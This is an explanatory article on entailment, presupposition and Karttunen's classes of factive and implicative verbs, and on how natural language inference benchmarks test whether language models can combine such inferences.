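# Veridical inference and natural inference in tests of language models

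## What entailment, presupposition and the inference task are

Veridical inference is the step from a sentence to a conclusion about the clause inside it. For example, we can conclude that Ann left from "Ann managed to leave" but not from "Ann hoped to leave". In some recent tests of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text), natural inference means inferring one sentence from another by the meaning of a word or the structure of the sentence, such as inferring "a child left" from "a boy left". Linguists have worked on veridical inference since about 1970. Computer scientists now chain the two kinds of inference together to test whether a language model can combine things it has learned separately.

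Take three sentences that differ in one verb:

- Tom managed to catch his dog.
- Tom tried to catch his dog.
- Tom failed to catch his dog.

A reader can infer from the first sentence that Tom caught his dog, and from the third that he did not. The second supports neither inference, since people who try sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. All three sentences have the same complement, the clause or infinitive under a verb (here "to catch his dog"), so the difference must come from the verb. A common notation uses s for the complement, written out as "Tom caught his dog", and f(s) for the whole sentence.

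"Tom managed to catch his dog" entails "Tom caught his pet", but the inference takes two steps, one from managing to catching and one from dog to pet. "Tom tried to catch his dog" leaves open whether he caught his pet. With "Tom failed to catch his dog", the answer depends on what "his pet" means. If it can only mean the dog, Tom didn't catch his pet. If it means any pet of his, he may have missed the dog and caught the cat.

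### Entailment

A sentence A entails a sentence B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. One imaginable case with A true and B false, however far-fetched, is enough to rule out an entailment. Boston University's *Semantics 1* (2009), a course handout, tests for entailment by asserting A, denying B and checking for a contradiction. "Tom managed to catch his dog, but he didn't catch it" is a contradiction, so "Tom managed to catch his dog" entails "Tom caught his dog". Replacing "managed" with "tried" removes the contradiction, so "Tom tried to catch his dog" does not entail that he caught it. A can also entail B without B entailing A, as "Tom caught a dog" entails "Tom caught an animal" but not the reverse.

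Listeners conclude more than sentences entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example of a knave who stole most of the tarts. Most people would gather that he left some, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that he in fact stole them all. Philosophers call this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature. "Tom tried to catch his dog" can work the same way. The sentence does not entail that the dog got away, but a listener may reasonably guess that it did, and may well be right, since a speaker who knew that Tom had succeeded would probably have said so.

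### Presupposition and the negation test

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. The usual way to find one is to negate the sentence and see what survives. "Jo knows that Ann left" implies that Ann left. So does "Jo does not know that Ann left", at least normally; the negation changes what we learn about Jo and leaves Ann's departure alone. Compare "Tom did not manage to catch his dog", where the negation reverses the conclusion and the dog is still loose. (A verb's behaviour in the plain and in the negated sentence together make up its signature.)

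The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition based on this test, in which A presupposes B if B is true whenever A is true and also whenever the negation of A is true. The first condition is the definition of entailment, so "Ann left" is both an entailment and a presupposition of "Jo knows that Ann left". The contradiction test gives the same result, because nobody can sensibly say "Jo knows that Ann left, but Ann didn't leave". The linguist Gerald Gazdar argued from such facts that presuppositions are usually entailments too, as long as the word that triggers them is not under a negation or some other operator. In *Introduction to Semantics*, Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020) have students show that certain entailments are presuppositions, such as the inference from "Mary knows that the door is locked" to "the door is locked". They contrast these with "ordinary entailments",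 which do not survive negation.

In ordinary two-valued logic, this definition allows only trivial truths to be presupposed. Every situation makes either A or its negation true, so if both entail B, then B is true in every situation. But "Ann left" is not a trivial truth. One solution, which goes back to Frege and Strawson, is to let a sentence be neither true nor false when its presupposition fails. If Ann never left, then "Jo knows that Ann left" and its negation both lack a truth value. Robert Stalnaker instead treated presuppositions as what speakers, rather than sentences, take for granted in conversation.

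One verb can give rise to more than one inference, and the negation test sorts the inferences individually. The linguist Karttunen (2007) points out in *Word Play* that "manage to" commits the speaker to the view that there was some difficulty. That commitment survives negation, so "Tom did not manage to catch his dog" implies that Tom did not catch the dog but still suggests that the dog is hard to catch.

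The test can also fail. In 2008 an American general told Reuters that he didn't know that Mullah Omar was alive, and that he didn't know if Omar was dead either. He was plainly not taking it for granted that Omar was alive. "Don't know that" often loses its presupposition when the subject is "I", because a speaker who took the fact for granted would know it.

### The inference task and its labels

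Natural language inference (NLI) turns questions of this kind into a task for a computer. The program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three standard labels for the pair: entailment, contradiction or neutral.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs, a dataset known as SNLI. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Those became the entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs. For Tom the labels come out like this:

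| Premise | Hypothesis: Tom caught his dog | Hypothesis: Tom caught his pet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom managed to catch his dog | entailment | entailment |
| Tom tried to catch his dog | neutral | neutral |
| Tom failed to catch his dog | contradiction | contradiction if "his pet" is the dog, otherwise neutral |

The bottom-right cell is a known type of problem. Bowman and colleagues discuss a premise that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis that puts the sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same sinking, and neutral if they are not. Neither assumption works well for every pair. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost the only contradictions left are between broad universal claims. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for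 lunch today". Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by tying both sentences to a single photo, though they say this does not remove it completely.

Many tests of veridical inference use only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, with neutral and contradiction merged into the second. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) and *SETI* (Fu and Frank, 2023) both do this. Merging the labels makes the awkward cell harmless, because both candidate labels count as non-entailment. But it gives "Tom tried" and "Tom failed" the same label, so a model that cannot distinguish trying from failing loses no points. The merged label is also the more common one, so a program that always picks it is right 66% of the time on the two-label version of SNLI.

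### Where the correct answer comes from

A tester can take the correct labels from a theory or from people's judgments. Yanaka and colleagues mostly use theory. In semantic theory, "know" guarantees that its complement is true and "hope" does not, and the labels follow from that. This takes little effort, scales to tens of thousands of sentences, and lets the tester explain exactly why each sentence has its label. The weakness is that a mistake in the theory produces wrong labels, so a model's correct answers will be marked as errors.

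Labels from people depend on who answers and on what the tester asks them. Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for about a tenth of the SNLI pairs, and kept any label that at least three of the five people, including the original writer, had chosen. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and 2% ended up with no label. Agreement was weakest on neutral, the label for "Tom tried". Bowman and colleagues asked for hypotheses that were definitely true, whereas *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) deliberately used a looser question, whether the hypothesis could "very probably" describe the same scene. That wording allows guesses that would not count as entailments, possibly including the guess that Tom's dog got away.

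Disagreements between annotators about inference labels seem to reflect more than carelessness. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five people relabeled each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral. All five agreed on only 105 pairs, and on 31 pairs the majority now chose entailment. Annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The average was 5.39 on the unanimous pairs and still 4.67 on pairs that split three to two. These pairs are not typical of NLI data, since the researchers chose them to study how judgments shift when a photo replaces the caption. Still, many of the people who disagreed seem to have held different readings and been fairly sure of them.

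So the meaning of an error depends on where the label comes from. An answer that differs from a theory's label breaks a rule of the theory, though most readers may agree with the answer. If the label is instead the majority's judgment, the model's answer may reflect a reading that two in five people share.

### Systematicity

The reason for chaining inferences comes from an argument about the mind in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that you don't find English speakers who can say "John loves the girl" but can't say "the girl loves John". They call linguistic ability systematic, meaning that being able to understand some sentences is tied to being able to understand certain others. They contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where you could memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without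 knowing how to say "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat".

Their explanation is that speakers build both sentences from the same parts, and that each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs, which is the principle of compositionality. They apply the same reasoning to inference. A mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer P from "P and Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn meant this as an argument against neural networks as models of the mind, because nothing in a network's design guarantees that such abilities occur together. Even if they were right about the design, a network might learn systematic behaviour through training, and only a test can show whether it has.

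They also pointed out something useful for designing a test, which is that vocabulary is not systematic. People learn words separately, as if from a phrase book, so you can know what "cat" means without knowing what "deciduous conifer" means. The same goes for what a verb implies. You can't work out that "manage" guarantees success from knowing that "try" does not. A fair test therefore has to show the model the parts, or a wrong answer may only mean that it never learned the verb. The test must also hold back the combinations, because a model that has already seen "Tom managed to catch his dog, so Tom caught his pet" can get the item right from memory.

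Yanaka and colleagues train a model on examples showing that "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" entails "A boy was playing a guitar" and, separately, that "A boy was playing a guitar" entails "A kid was playing a guitar." They then test whether the model can infer the last sentence directly from the first. Thirty verbs and 1,000 sentence pairs give 30,000 such combinations, more than anyone would want a model to learn one at a time. Fu and Frank add a harder version in which the sentence also changes between training and testing. The model might learn the step from "boy" to "kid" from a sentence about a boy jumping into water, then be tested on one about a boy playing in the mud, which makes it harder to succeed by matching familiar strings of words.

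### Two kinds of model, and what accuracy leaves out

The earlier tests mostly used fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT. Such a model is first trained on a large amount of plain text, then on labeled premise-hypothesis pairs, after which it can only output one of those labels. A prompted large language model gets no extra training for the task. The tester asks the question in words and reads the label from the response.

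Riedler and colleagues, for instance, posed NLI as a multiple-choice question, shuffled which letter stood for which label, and took the most probable of the three letters under the model as its answer. Systematicity is harder to test in a prompted model than in a fine-tuned classifier. When fine-tuning a classifier, the tester picks the labelled examples and can leave out the combinations to be tested. But a prompted model has been trained on a large part of the web, so it is hard to be sure that any combination is new to it.

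For both kinds of model, the result is usually a single number, the share of labels the model gets right. A model can score well without making the inference. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a classifier can often find the right label without seeing the premise, partly because crowd workers tended to use negation when they wrote contradictions. In the combination test of Yanaka and colleagues, three quarters of the items are labelled non-entailment, so a program that always gives that answer scores 75%.

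By distinguishing entailment, presupposition and the two kinds of inference, a tester can find failures that don't show in an overall accuracy score. In the Tom table, for example, if there are two labels, two of the six cells are entailment and four are non-entailment. A program that always answers "non-entailment" gets four right, or 67%. A model that knows all three verbs and knows that dogs are pets, but cannot combine the two and answers "non-entailment" to every question about the pet, gets five right, or 83%. It misses "Tom managed to catch his dog, so Tom caught his pet", the only item that requires combining two entailments to reach the right answer.

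## Factive and implicative verbs, and how to compute what they imply

Veridical inference depends on the verb, so a reader or a program has to know what each verb implies. Linguists record this as the verb's signature, and a short procedure uses these signatures to work out what follows from a sentence with several stacked verbs.

### Karttunen's classes

The classes come mostly from two early papers by Karttunen. *On the semantics of complement sentences* (1970) distinguished at least seven, including the counterfactives, such as "pretend". *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions* (1971) also listed seven, but left out the counterfactives and added a class for "hesitate". That makes eight classes, and verbs like "want", which imply nothing about their complements, make a ninth. There are also nine possible signatures, because a verb can have +, − or 0 in the plain sentence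 and any of the same three in the negated one. In the table, → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

| Signature | Class | Verbs | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +/+ | factive | know that, realize that, forget that | f(s) → s; ¬f(s) → s |
| −/− | counterfactive | pretend that | f(s) → ¬s; ¬f(s) → ¬s |
| +/− | implicative | manage to, remember to, bother to | f(s) → s; ¬f(s) → ¬s |
| −/+ | negative implicative | fail to, forget to, avoid | f(s) → ¬s; ¬f(s) → s |
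| +/0 | if-verb | force, cause | f(s) → s |
| −/0 | negative if-verb | prevent, refuse to | f(s) → ¬s |
| 0/− | only-if verb | be able to, attempt to | ¬f(s) → ¬s |
| 0/+ | negative only-if verb | hesitate to | ¬f(s) → s |
| 0/0 | neutral | want to, hope to | nothing |

A factive verb presupposes its complement, so the speaker is committed to the complement being true even when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. For example, "Is it odd that Bill is alone?" still implies that Bill is alone.

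The counterfactive row is the least reliable. "John pretended that Mary was sick" normally implies that she wasn't, but "pretend" does not strictly entail that its complement is false, because a boy can pretend that there is a burglar downstairs when, unknown to him, there is one. The inference from the negated sentence looks even weaker, since "John did not pretend that Mary was sick; she really was" makes sense.

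Implicative verbs, like factives, imply that their complement is true in affirmative sentences, but when negated they imply that it is false. "Sheila bothered to come" implies that she came, and "Sheila didn't bother to come, but she came nevertheless" is a contradiction. Negative implicatives reverse these implications, so someone who avoided getting caught in traffic didn't get caught, and someone who didn't avoid it did. A time expression in the main clause also applies to the complement of an implicative, but not necessarily to that of a factive. If Bill happened to break a window yesterday, he broke it yesterday, whereas if Mary realized yesterday that Bill had broken a window, he may have broken it last week.

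Karttunen calls the next four classes one-way implicatives, because either the plain sentence or the negated one licenses a conclusion, but not both. "John forced Mary to stay home" implies that she stayed, but if John did not force her, she may have gone out or stayed in by choice. "Prevented" implies that something did not happen, while "did not prevent" implies neither that it happened nor that it didn't. With "be able to", only the negated sentence licenses a conclusion. If Sebastian was not able to leave the country, he didn't leave, but if he was able to, he may have decided against it. The same is true of "hesitate". "Bill did not hesitate to call him a liar" implies that Bill called him a liar, but if Bill hesitated, he may or may not have gone ahead. Karttunen found no other verb that certainly belonged with "hesitate".

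Phrases with similar wording can have different signatures. "Have the foresight to" is a two-way implicative like "manage to", while "have the opportunity to" is an only-if expression. "Have permission to" implies nothing in either direction, since people often do things without permission.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Karttunen explained why "manage to" and "bother to" share a signature despite their different meanings by proposing that each verb stands for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the complement to be true. The condition is making an effort for "bother", showing enough skill or ingenuity for "manage", and chance for "happen". The plain sentence asserts that the condition held, which is sufficient for the complement to be true. The negated sentence denies that it held, and because the condition was necessary, the complement is false. If-verbs express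 only a sufficient condition, and only-if verbs express only a necessary one.

"Manage to" raises a logical puzzle. If f(s) entails s and ¬f(s) entails ¬s, then in ordinary logic s also entails f(s), by contraposition of the second entailment. f(s) and s would then be equivalent, and "manage to" would add nothing to the meaning of a sentence. But "John didn't manage to kiss Mary" suggests that he tried, whereas "John didn't kiss Mary" can describe a man who never thought of it.

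In 1971, Karttunen avoided making "John managed to kiss Mary" equivalent to "John kissed Mary" by using "implies" in a weaker sense than "entails". P implies Q if anyone who asserts P ought to believe Q. It doesn't follow that anyone who denies Q ought to deny P, so P can imply Q without not-Q implying not-P. Presupposition can also be used to avoid the equivalence. If "John managed to kiss Mary" is neither true nor false when its presupposition fails, then "John kissed Mary" can be true when "John managed to kiss Mary" is not.

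"Manage" does not presuppose effort, trying, intention or unlikeliness, though all four have been suggested. Harry can manage to insult Ursula without trying, gun manufacturers have "easily managed" to get around laws, and a party can manage to strengthen its position exactly as everyone expected.

### Nadathur's causal account

Nadathur (2023), in *Causal semantics for implicative verbs*, makes progress by starting from verbs that are more specific than "manage". "Ana dared to enter the cave" has three parts on this account:

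- It presupposes that acting bravely was causally necessary for Ana to enter.
- It asserts that Ana acted bravely.
- It presupposes that nothing else stood in the way, so that acting bravely was also causally sufficient.

The asserted part and the sufficiency presupposition together imply that Ana entered. "Ana did not dare to enter the cave" means that she did not act bravely, and since acting bravely was necessary for entering, it follows that she stayed out. "Manage" works the same way, but it does not specify the required action, and listeners infer effort, skill or luck from the context.

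Nadathur formalises causes with structural equations, which fix whether an event happens from whether its causes do. One example is an invented version of the Dreyfus affair, in which a would-be spy tries to reach the Germans by radio:

- message = intention AND nerve
- contact = message AND someone listening AND NOT garbled

Suppose we know only that Dreyfus has the intention. Nerve is then the only other thing he needs to send a message, so "Dreyfus dared to send a message" sounds fine. He also needs nerve to establish communication, but nerve may not be enough, because perhaps nobody is listening, so "Dreyfus dared to establish communication" sounds odd. "Dreyfus managed to establish communication" sounds fine because "manage" allows the missing condition to be a combination of nerve, a listener and a clear signal.

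The condition has to be a cause. If Amira, who obeys the law and has long wanted to try wine, turns 21 in the United States, her age becomes the necessary and sufficient condition for her drinking a glass. But that condition is only legal, so "Amira managed to drink a glass of wine" makes us wonder what the practical difficulty was.

There are two main rivals. In 1979 Karttunen and Stanley Peters proposed that a sentence with "manage" asserts the same thing as its complement and only presupposes effort. If so, adding a reason should have the same effect with or without "manage", but it doesn't. In "Juno managed to open the safe because it was unlocked", the reason explains how she succeeded. In "Juno opened the safe because it was unlocked", it explains why she felt like opening it. Baglini and Francez (2016) also use causes, but on their account the sentence presupposes a background situation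 that is already in place and asserts that this situation brought about what the complement describes. Nadathur objects that this can't work for "dare", because the negated sentence denies bravery, so bravery can't be part of a background shared by the positive and negated sentences.

Nadathur's account handles one-way verbs well. The Finnish verb *jaksaa*, roughly "have the strength to", presupposes that strength is necessary for the action but not that it is sufficient, so a Finnish speaker can say that Sampo had the strength to fight but his opponent fled. On this account, one-way and two-way verbs assert the same kind of thing and differ only in whether they presuppose sufficiency, which may be partly why people confuse them so easily.

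### Veridical and factive are different properties

The definition of "veridical" comes from work on where words like "any" can occur ("Did she eat any cookies?" but not "She ate any cookies"). Giannakidou, in *The prospective as nonveridical*, traces it to the linguist Frans Zwarts in 1995. An operator F is anything that combines with a sentence p to make a larger sentence Fp, so adverbs and negation count as well as verbs. F is veridical if Fp entails p, and antiveridical if Fp entails not-p, as with "not" and "fail to".

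Some definitions of nonveridicality count antiveridical operators as nonveridical. Giannakidou's *Inquisitive assertions and nonveridicality* also gives a version that separates the two, so that "nonveridical" covers only operators that leave p open. This version is more useful for inference tests because veridical, antiveridical and nonveridical then match the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral.

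The definition covers only Fp, not its negation, so it fixes the first value of a verb's signature and leaves the second open. "Know that" (+/+), "manage to" (+/−) and "force" (+/0) are all veridical, but only "know that" is factive. Egré (2008), in *Question-Embedding and Factivity*, gives "prove" as another verb that is veridical but not factive. If John has proved that Mary was not there, she was not there, but if he has not proved it, she may or may not have been there.

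If presupposing p means that both a sentence and its negation entail p, then every factive verb is veridical. Egré thinks that "regret" may be factive without being veridical, on a looser notion of presupposition. If John wrongly thinks that Mary has married, we can still say that he regrets that she is no longer single, even though she is still single. Replacing "regrets" with "knows" produces a contradiction. One reply is that such sentences report what John would say from his own point of view, but the contrast with "knows" is a reason to doubt that this explains everything. If Egré is right, "regret" does not strictly have the +/+ signature that linguists usually give it, although +/+ still describes what people normally conclude.

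The terminology is confusing. Egré notes that philosophers and logicians generally call any veridical verb factive, which would make "manage" factive, and Giannakidou describes the Zwarts notion as equivalent to factivity. Ross and Pavlick, who tested BERT on such verbs, introduce veridicality with a negated "know" sentence, which also shows factivity. So a claim that a model "handles veridical verbs" could be about the plain sentence, the negated sentence or both, and giving the verbs' signatures removes this ambiguity.

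### What a signature belongs to

Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen turned the classes into a working program in their 2006 paper *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*. No public dictionary of verbs contained the information, so they compiled it themselves. They started from the most frequent verbs in the British National Corpus, searched the web for examples of each, and relied on agreement between several annotators. Of 1,250 relevant verbs, they classified 400 in a first pass. Only about a third of those implied anything about their complements, and the rest were neutral.

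They could not assign signatures to verbs alone. "Ed forgot that the door was closed" implies that the door was closed, and so does "Ed did not forget that the door was closed". "Ed forgot to close the door" implies that he didn't close it, and "Ed did not forget to close the door" implies that he did. So "forget that" is +/+ and "forget to" is −/+, and a program that looks up "forget" without checking what follows it will get half of these wrong. ("Forget to" has a presupposition too, that Ed meant to close the door or ought to have done so, and this survives the negation. The signature ignores it.)

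Even the verb and the type of complement together do not always determine what a sentence implies. Karttunen pointed out in 1971 that "It is certain that Sheila left" commits the speaker to her having left, but "Bill is certain that Sheila left" commits only Bill. Tense and the choice of subject also affect the implication. Zaenen and Karttunen, in *Veridicity annotation in the lexicon*, asked crowd workers about sentences with the adjective "fool hearted" (presumably "foolhardy"). When the sentence was about John and in the past tense, nine out of ten concluded that he had gone on his trip around the world. When it was in the present tense and named nobody, only four out of ten concluded that the trip had happened, presumably because many read the sentence as a general remark about such trips. Tense can make an even bigger difference with "lucky". Somebody who "was lucky to break even" did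 so, but somebody who "will be lucky to break even" probably won't.

Zaenen and Karttunen suggest treating a signature as a statement about a typical sentence and specifying what counts as typical. Test designers can follow that advice by using only past-tense sentences about particular people or events, but their results then apply only to such sentences.

### Computing the polarity of stacked verbs

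A sentence can contain several of these verbs, each inside the complement of the one before. We can still use their signatures to compute what the sentence implies if we apply them from the outside in. We start with + because the speaker asserts the whole sentence. At each verb, we take the first value of its signature if the current sign is +, and the second if it is −. That value becomes the sign for the verb's complement, and we stop if it is 0. We treat "not" as a word with the signature −/+.

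Take "Ann did not fail to remember to lock the door":

1. The whole sentence is +.
2. "Not" (−/+) turns + into −, so Ann did not fail.
3. "Fail to" (−/+) turns − into +, so Ann remembered.
4. "Remember to" (+/−) keeps +, so Ann locked the door.

Nairn and colleagues define the procedure more generally, because a program may also need to compute what follows from a part of the sentence. They give every clause a true list, which contains the clauses relative to which it is true, and a false list, which contains the clauses relative to which it is false. Each clause is on its own true list. If the first value of the verb above a clause is +, the entries on the parent clause's true list are added to the new clause's true list. If it is −, they are added to its false list, and if it is 0, they are added to neither. The second value determines in the same way where the entries on the parent's false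 list are added. For Ann and the door, the lists are as follows.

| Clause | Word above it | True relative to | False relative to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| whole sentence | none | itself | nothing |
| Ann failed to remember | not (−/+) | itself | whole sentence |
| Ann remembered to lock it | fail to (−/+) | itself; whole sentence | "failed" clause |
| Ann locked the door | remember to (+/−) | itself; "remembered" clause; whole sentence | "failed" clause |

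The last row contains the conclusion we want, that Ann locked the door if the whole sentence is true, and also that she would not have locked it if she had failed to remember. The lists are useful for sentences about beliefs. The program cannot determine from "John believes that Ed managed to leave" whether Ed left, but it can conclude that John believes he did, because Ed's leaving is true relative to the clause about managing.

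Now take "Ann did not force Tom to remember to lock the door":

1. The whole sentence is +.
2. "Not" (−/+) turns + into −, so Ann did not force Tom.
3. "Force" (+/0) turns − into 0, so Tom may or may not have remembered.
4. "Remember to" has no sign to work on, and nothing follows about the door.

A 0 blocks every later conclusion as well as the next one, because each clause inherits only from its parent. The whole sentence was on the false list of the clause about forcing, and the 0 discarded that list, so no verb further down can put the whole sentence back on a list. If we remove "not", the signs are +, +, + and the sentence implies that Tom locked the door.

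The order of the verbs matters too. "Ed attempted to leave" implies nothing about whether he left, since "attempt to" is 0/−. "Ed refused to attempt to leave" implies that he stayed, because "refuse to" puts "attempt to" in a negative context, where its sign is −. In "Ed refused not to attempt to leave", the signs run +, −, +, 0, so the sentence implies nothing about whether he left.

Karttunen had already worked through such chains by hand in 1971. The most elaborate concerns whether Sheila tried a new detergent. It combines "have the foresight", "force", "prevent" and "have an opportunity", with a "not" before each of the first two. The signs run +, −, −, +, +, −, −, so she did not try it. Karttunen reports that most people are unsure at first but come to agree with this answer. Their agreement is some support for the rule, but their initial uncertainty means that a model's mistake on such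 a sentence is weak evidence that it lacks the rule.

The 2006 definition presents the ways of inheriting a list as alternatives, but with a factive, the parent's true list and false list must both go onto the complement's true list. Otherwise the program would not infer from "Ed did not forget that the door was closed" that the door was closed. A deeper problem is that a presupposition can hold even under a verb marked 0. "Tom wants to forget that Jo left" normally implies that Jo left. Under the definition, however, "want to" (0/0) removes the whole sentence from the lists, so "forget that" has no entry to pass to its complement, and the program does not infer that Jo left. A 0 blocks entailments, but presuppositions need separate rules for negation, questions and conditionals.

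### Invited inferences

"He did not refuse to speak" suggests that he spoke but does not imply it. The table lists "refuse to" as −/0, so nothing follows when it is negated, and a speaker can add "nobody asked him to" without contradiction. Nairn and colleagues give the similar example of Ed, who did not refuse to participate because he wasn't even eligible. "He did not fail to speak" does imply that he spoke, so a speaker cannot add that he stayed silent without contradiction.

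Karttunen explains these suggestions with an idea from Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky. If I say "I'll give you five dollars if you mow the lawn", you will assume that you get nothing if you don't. I haven't said so, and I could add that I'll pay you either way, but then you would wonder why I mentioned the lawn. People tend to hear "if" as "if and only if", and Geis and Zwicky call the extra conclusion an invited inference.

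The same habit turns one-way verbs into two-way verbs. People fill in the 0 with the opposite of the other sign:

- "Force" (+/0) and "be able to" (0/−) come to look like "manage to" (+/−).
- "Refuse to" (−/0) comes to look like "fail to" (−/+).

So "Bill did not force Mary to change her mind" suggests that she didn't change it, and "John was able to leave early" suggests that he left early. The suggestion disappears when the context supplies another explanation, as in Karttunen's "John's wooden leg didn't keep him from dancing with Mary, but her husband did".

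Invited inferences are often reasonable. Nairn and colleagues imagine a student who asks a professor, "Did you have the time to read my paper?" If the professor says yes without having read it, the answer may be literally true, but the student can rightly feel misled. Sentences that invite inferences are therefore awkward test items. A tester who follows the signatures will label "He did not refuse to speak, so he spoke" as neutral, but someone asked what is very probably true might well call it an entailment without misunderstanding English. Only experiments can settle how often readers depart from the signatures.

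Invited inferences can also unblock a chain. If we take "Ann did not force Tom to remember to lock the door" to mean that Tom did not remember, we conclude that the door stayed unlocked. Specialists can also mistake an invited inference for an entailment. In a 2007 lecture, Karttunen listed "prevent" as a one-way verb, and on the same page gave "Bill failed to prevent John from taking a picture" as a sentence that entails that John took one. By the table, "fail to" turns + into −, and "prevent" (−/0) turns − into 0. John was free to take a picture, and probably did, but his camera might have had no film.

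## Presuppositions under negation, questions and conditionals

The procedure for stacked verbs works for entailments but not for presuppositions, which often survive where entailments do not. The difference shows up when we put a factive verb and an implicative verb into the same larger sentences:

| | Factive | Implicative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | Jo doesn't know that Ann left. | Tom didn't manage to catch his dog. |
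| Question | Does Jo know that Ann left? | Did Tom manage to catch his dog? |
| Possibility | Maybe Jo knows that Ann left. | Maybe Tom managed to catch his dog. |
| Condition | If Jo knows that Ann left, she'll call. | If Tom managed to catch his dog, he'll call. |

Every sentence about Jo normally implies that Ann left, though the implication is stronger for some readers than for others. None of the sentences about Tom implies that he caught his dog. Linguists say that the presupposition of "know" projects.

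Trying several of these frames helps because negation alone can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, while "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

A speaker can also cancel a projected presupposition. For example, someone can ask whether it was the knave that stole the tarts and then answer, "Certainly not. There is no knave here." The same remark would contradict the plain statement that it was the knave. A projected presupposition is therefore weaker than a strict entailment, which makes it harder to label.

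### Holes, plugs and filters

The projection problem is the question of which presuppositions of a sentence's parts become presuppositions of the whole sentence. Terence Langendoen and Harris Savin, who named the problem, thought that all of them do. *Presuppositions of Compound Sentences* (Karttunen, 1973) discusses two kinds of counterexample. "All of Jack's children are bald" presupposes that Jack has children, but "If Jack has children, then all of Jack's children are bald" does not. "Cecilia asked Fred to kiss her again" doesn't commit the speaker to an earlier kiss, since Cecilia may be misremembering.

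Karttunen sorted the expressions that can stand above a clause into three groups:

- **Holes** let all the presuppositions of the clause through. They include "know", "regret", "stop", "manage", "force", "hesitate", "be possible" and ordinary "not".
- **Plugs** block all of them. They are mostly verbs for reporting what somebody said, such as "say", "ask", "promise", "order" and "accuse".
- **Filters** block some of them. They are "if ... then", "and" and "either ... or".

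A hole can let a presupposition through even when it blocks an entailment. "Fred hesitated to stop smoking" leaves open whether he stopped, but it still implies that he smoked. Plugs sometimes let presuppositions through too. "I ask you to stop smoking" presupposes that you smoke, because the speaker is making the request rather than reporting one.

For a sentence of the form "If A then B", the filtering rule has two parts:

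1. The whole sentence has every presupposition of A.
2. The whole sentence has every presupposition of B, except those that A entails.

When B is "Fred will kiss Cecilia again", it presupposes that Fred has kissed Cecilia before. What happens to this presupposition depends on the verb in A.

- "If Fred has managed to kiss Cecilia, he will kiss her again." "Manage to" is +/−, so A entails that Fred has kissed Cecilia. The rule filters the presupposition out, and a speaker can say this without knowing whether the two have ever kissed.
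- "If Fred has agreed to kiss Cecilia, he will kiss her again." People can agree to things and not do them, so A does not entail a kiss. The presupposition survives, and the whole sentence takes an earlier kiss for granted.

So a reader has to get the veridical inference from "manage" right to work out what the conditional presupposes. "And" follows the same rule as "if". In "Either A or B", the negation of A filters B's presuppositions, as in "Either Jack has no children or all of Jack's children are bald".

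The rule needs to be amended to account for background knowledge. In "If Theo marries Ann, he will regret marrying a lawyer", the factive verb "regret" presupposes that Theo will marry a lawyer. "Theo marries Ann" does not entail this by itself, but if everyone knows that Ann is a lawyer, the sentence as a whole clearly leaves open whether Theo will marry one. Karttunen therefore lets A combine with background facts, provided that those facts are compatible with A and don't entail the presupposition without it. As a result, a sentence no longer has a fixed set of presuppositions. Someone who thinks Ann is a baker will draw a different conclusion from the sentence about Theo, and may find it puzzling. An annotator's label can likewise depend on what the annotator knows.

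### Beliefs and hopes

Karttunen could not decide in 1973 whether "believe" was a plug or a hole. The people he consulted disagreed about sentences like "Bill believes that Fred has stopped smoking": some thought it presupposed that Fred had smoked, and some didn't. The hardest case was of this type:

- Bill believed that Fred had been smoking and hoped that Fred would stop.

This leaves open whether Fred ever smoked. The filtering rule cannot explain why, because the first half entails only that Bill believed Fred had smoked. Karttunen reluctantly classed such verbs as plugs.

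A year later, in *Presupposition and linguistic context*, Karttunen (1974) gave a better answer. He asked what the context must already contain when the listener reaches each part of a sentence, instead of trying to compute a list of presuppositions for the whole sentence. For the complement of a verb like "believe" or "hope", the relevant context is what the subject believes. "Bill hopes that Fred will stop smoking" therefore requires, first of all, that Bill believes Fred smokes. The first half of the longer sentence about Bill supplies that belief, so the second half takes nothing further for granted.

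When we hear only that Bill hopes Fred will stop smoking, we often conclude that Fred does smoke, because Bill presumably has reasons to think so and the speaker hasn't suggested that he is wrong. But this is an extra inference, and a listener who doesn't make it has not misunderstood the sentence. That would explain why the people Karttunen consulted disagreed.

Sentences often presuppose something that isn't yet part of the context. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister" and nobody has mentioned a sister before, you simply accept that your colleague has one. Philosophers call this accommodation.

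### The proviso problem

The 1974 approach treats "If A then B" by adding A to the context and then checking whether the result entails what B presupposes. For "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", the context together with "Theo hates sonnets" must entail that Theo has a wife, so the context alone must entail "If Theo hates sonnets, then he has a wife". The theory therefore predicts a conditional presupposition, which is strange because readers simply infer that Theo has a wife. Bart Geurts called this mismatch the proviso problem in 1996.

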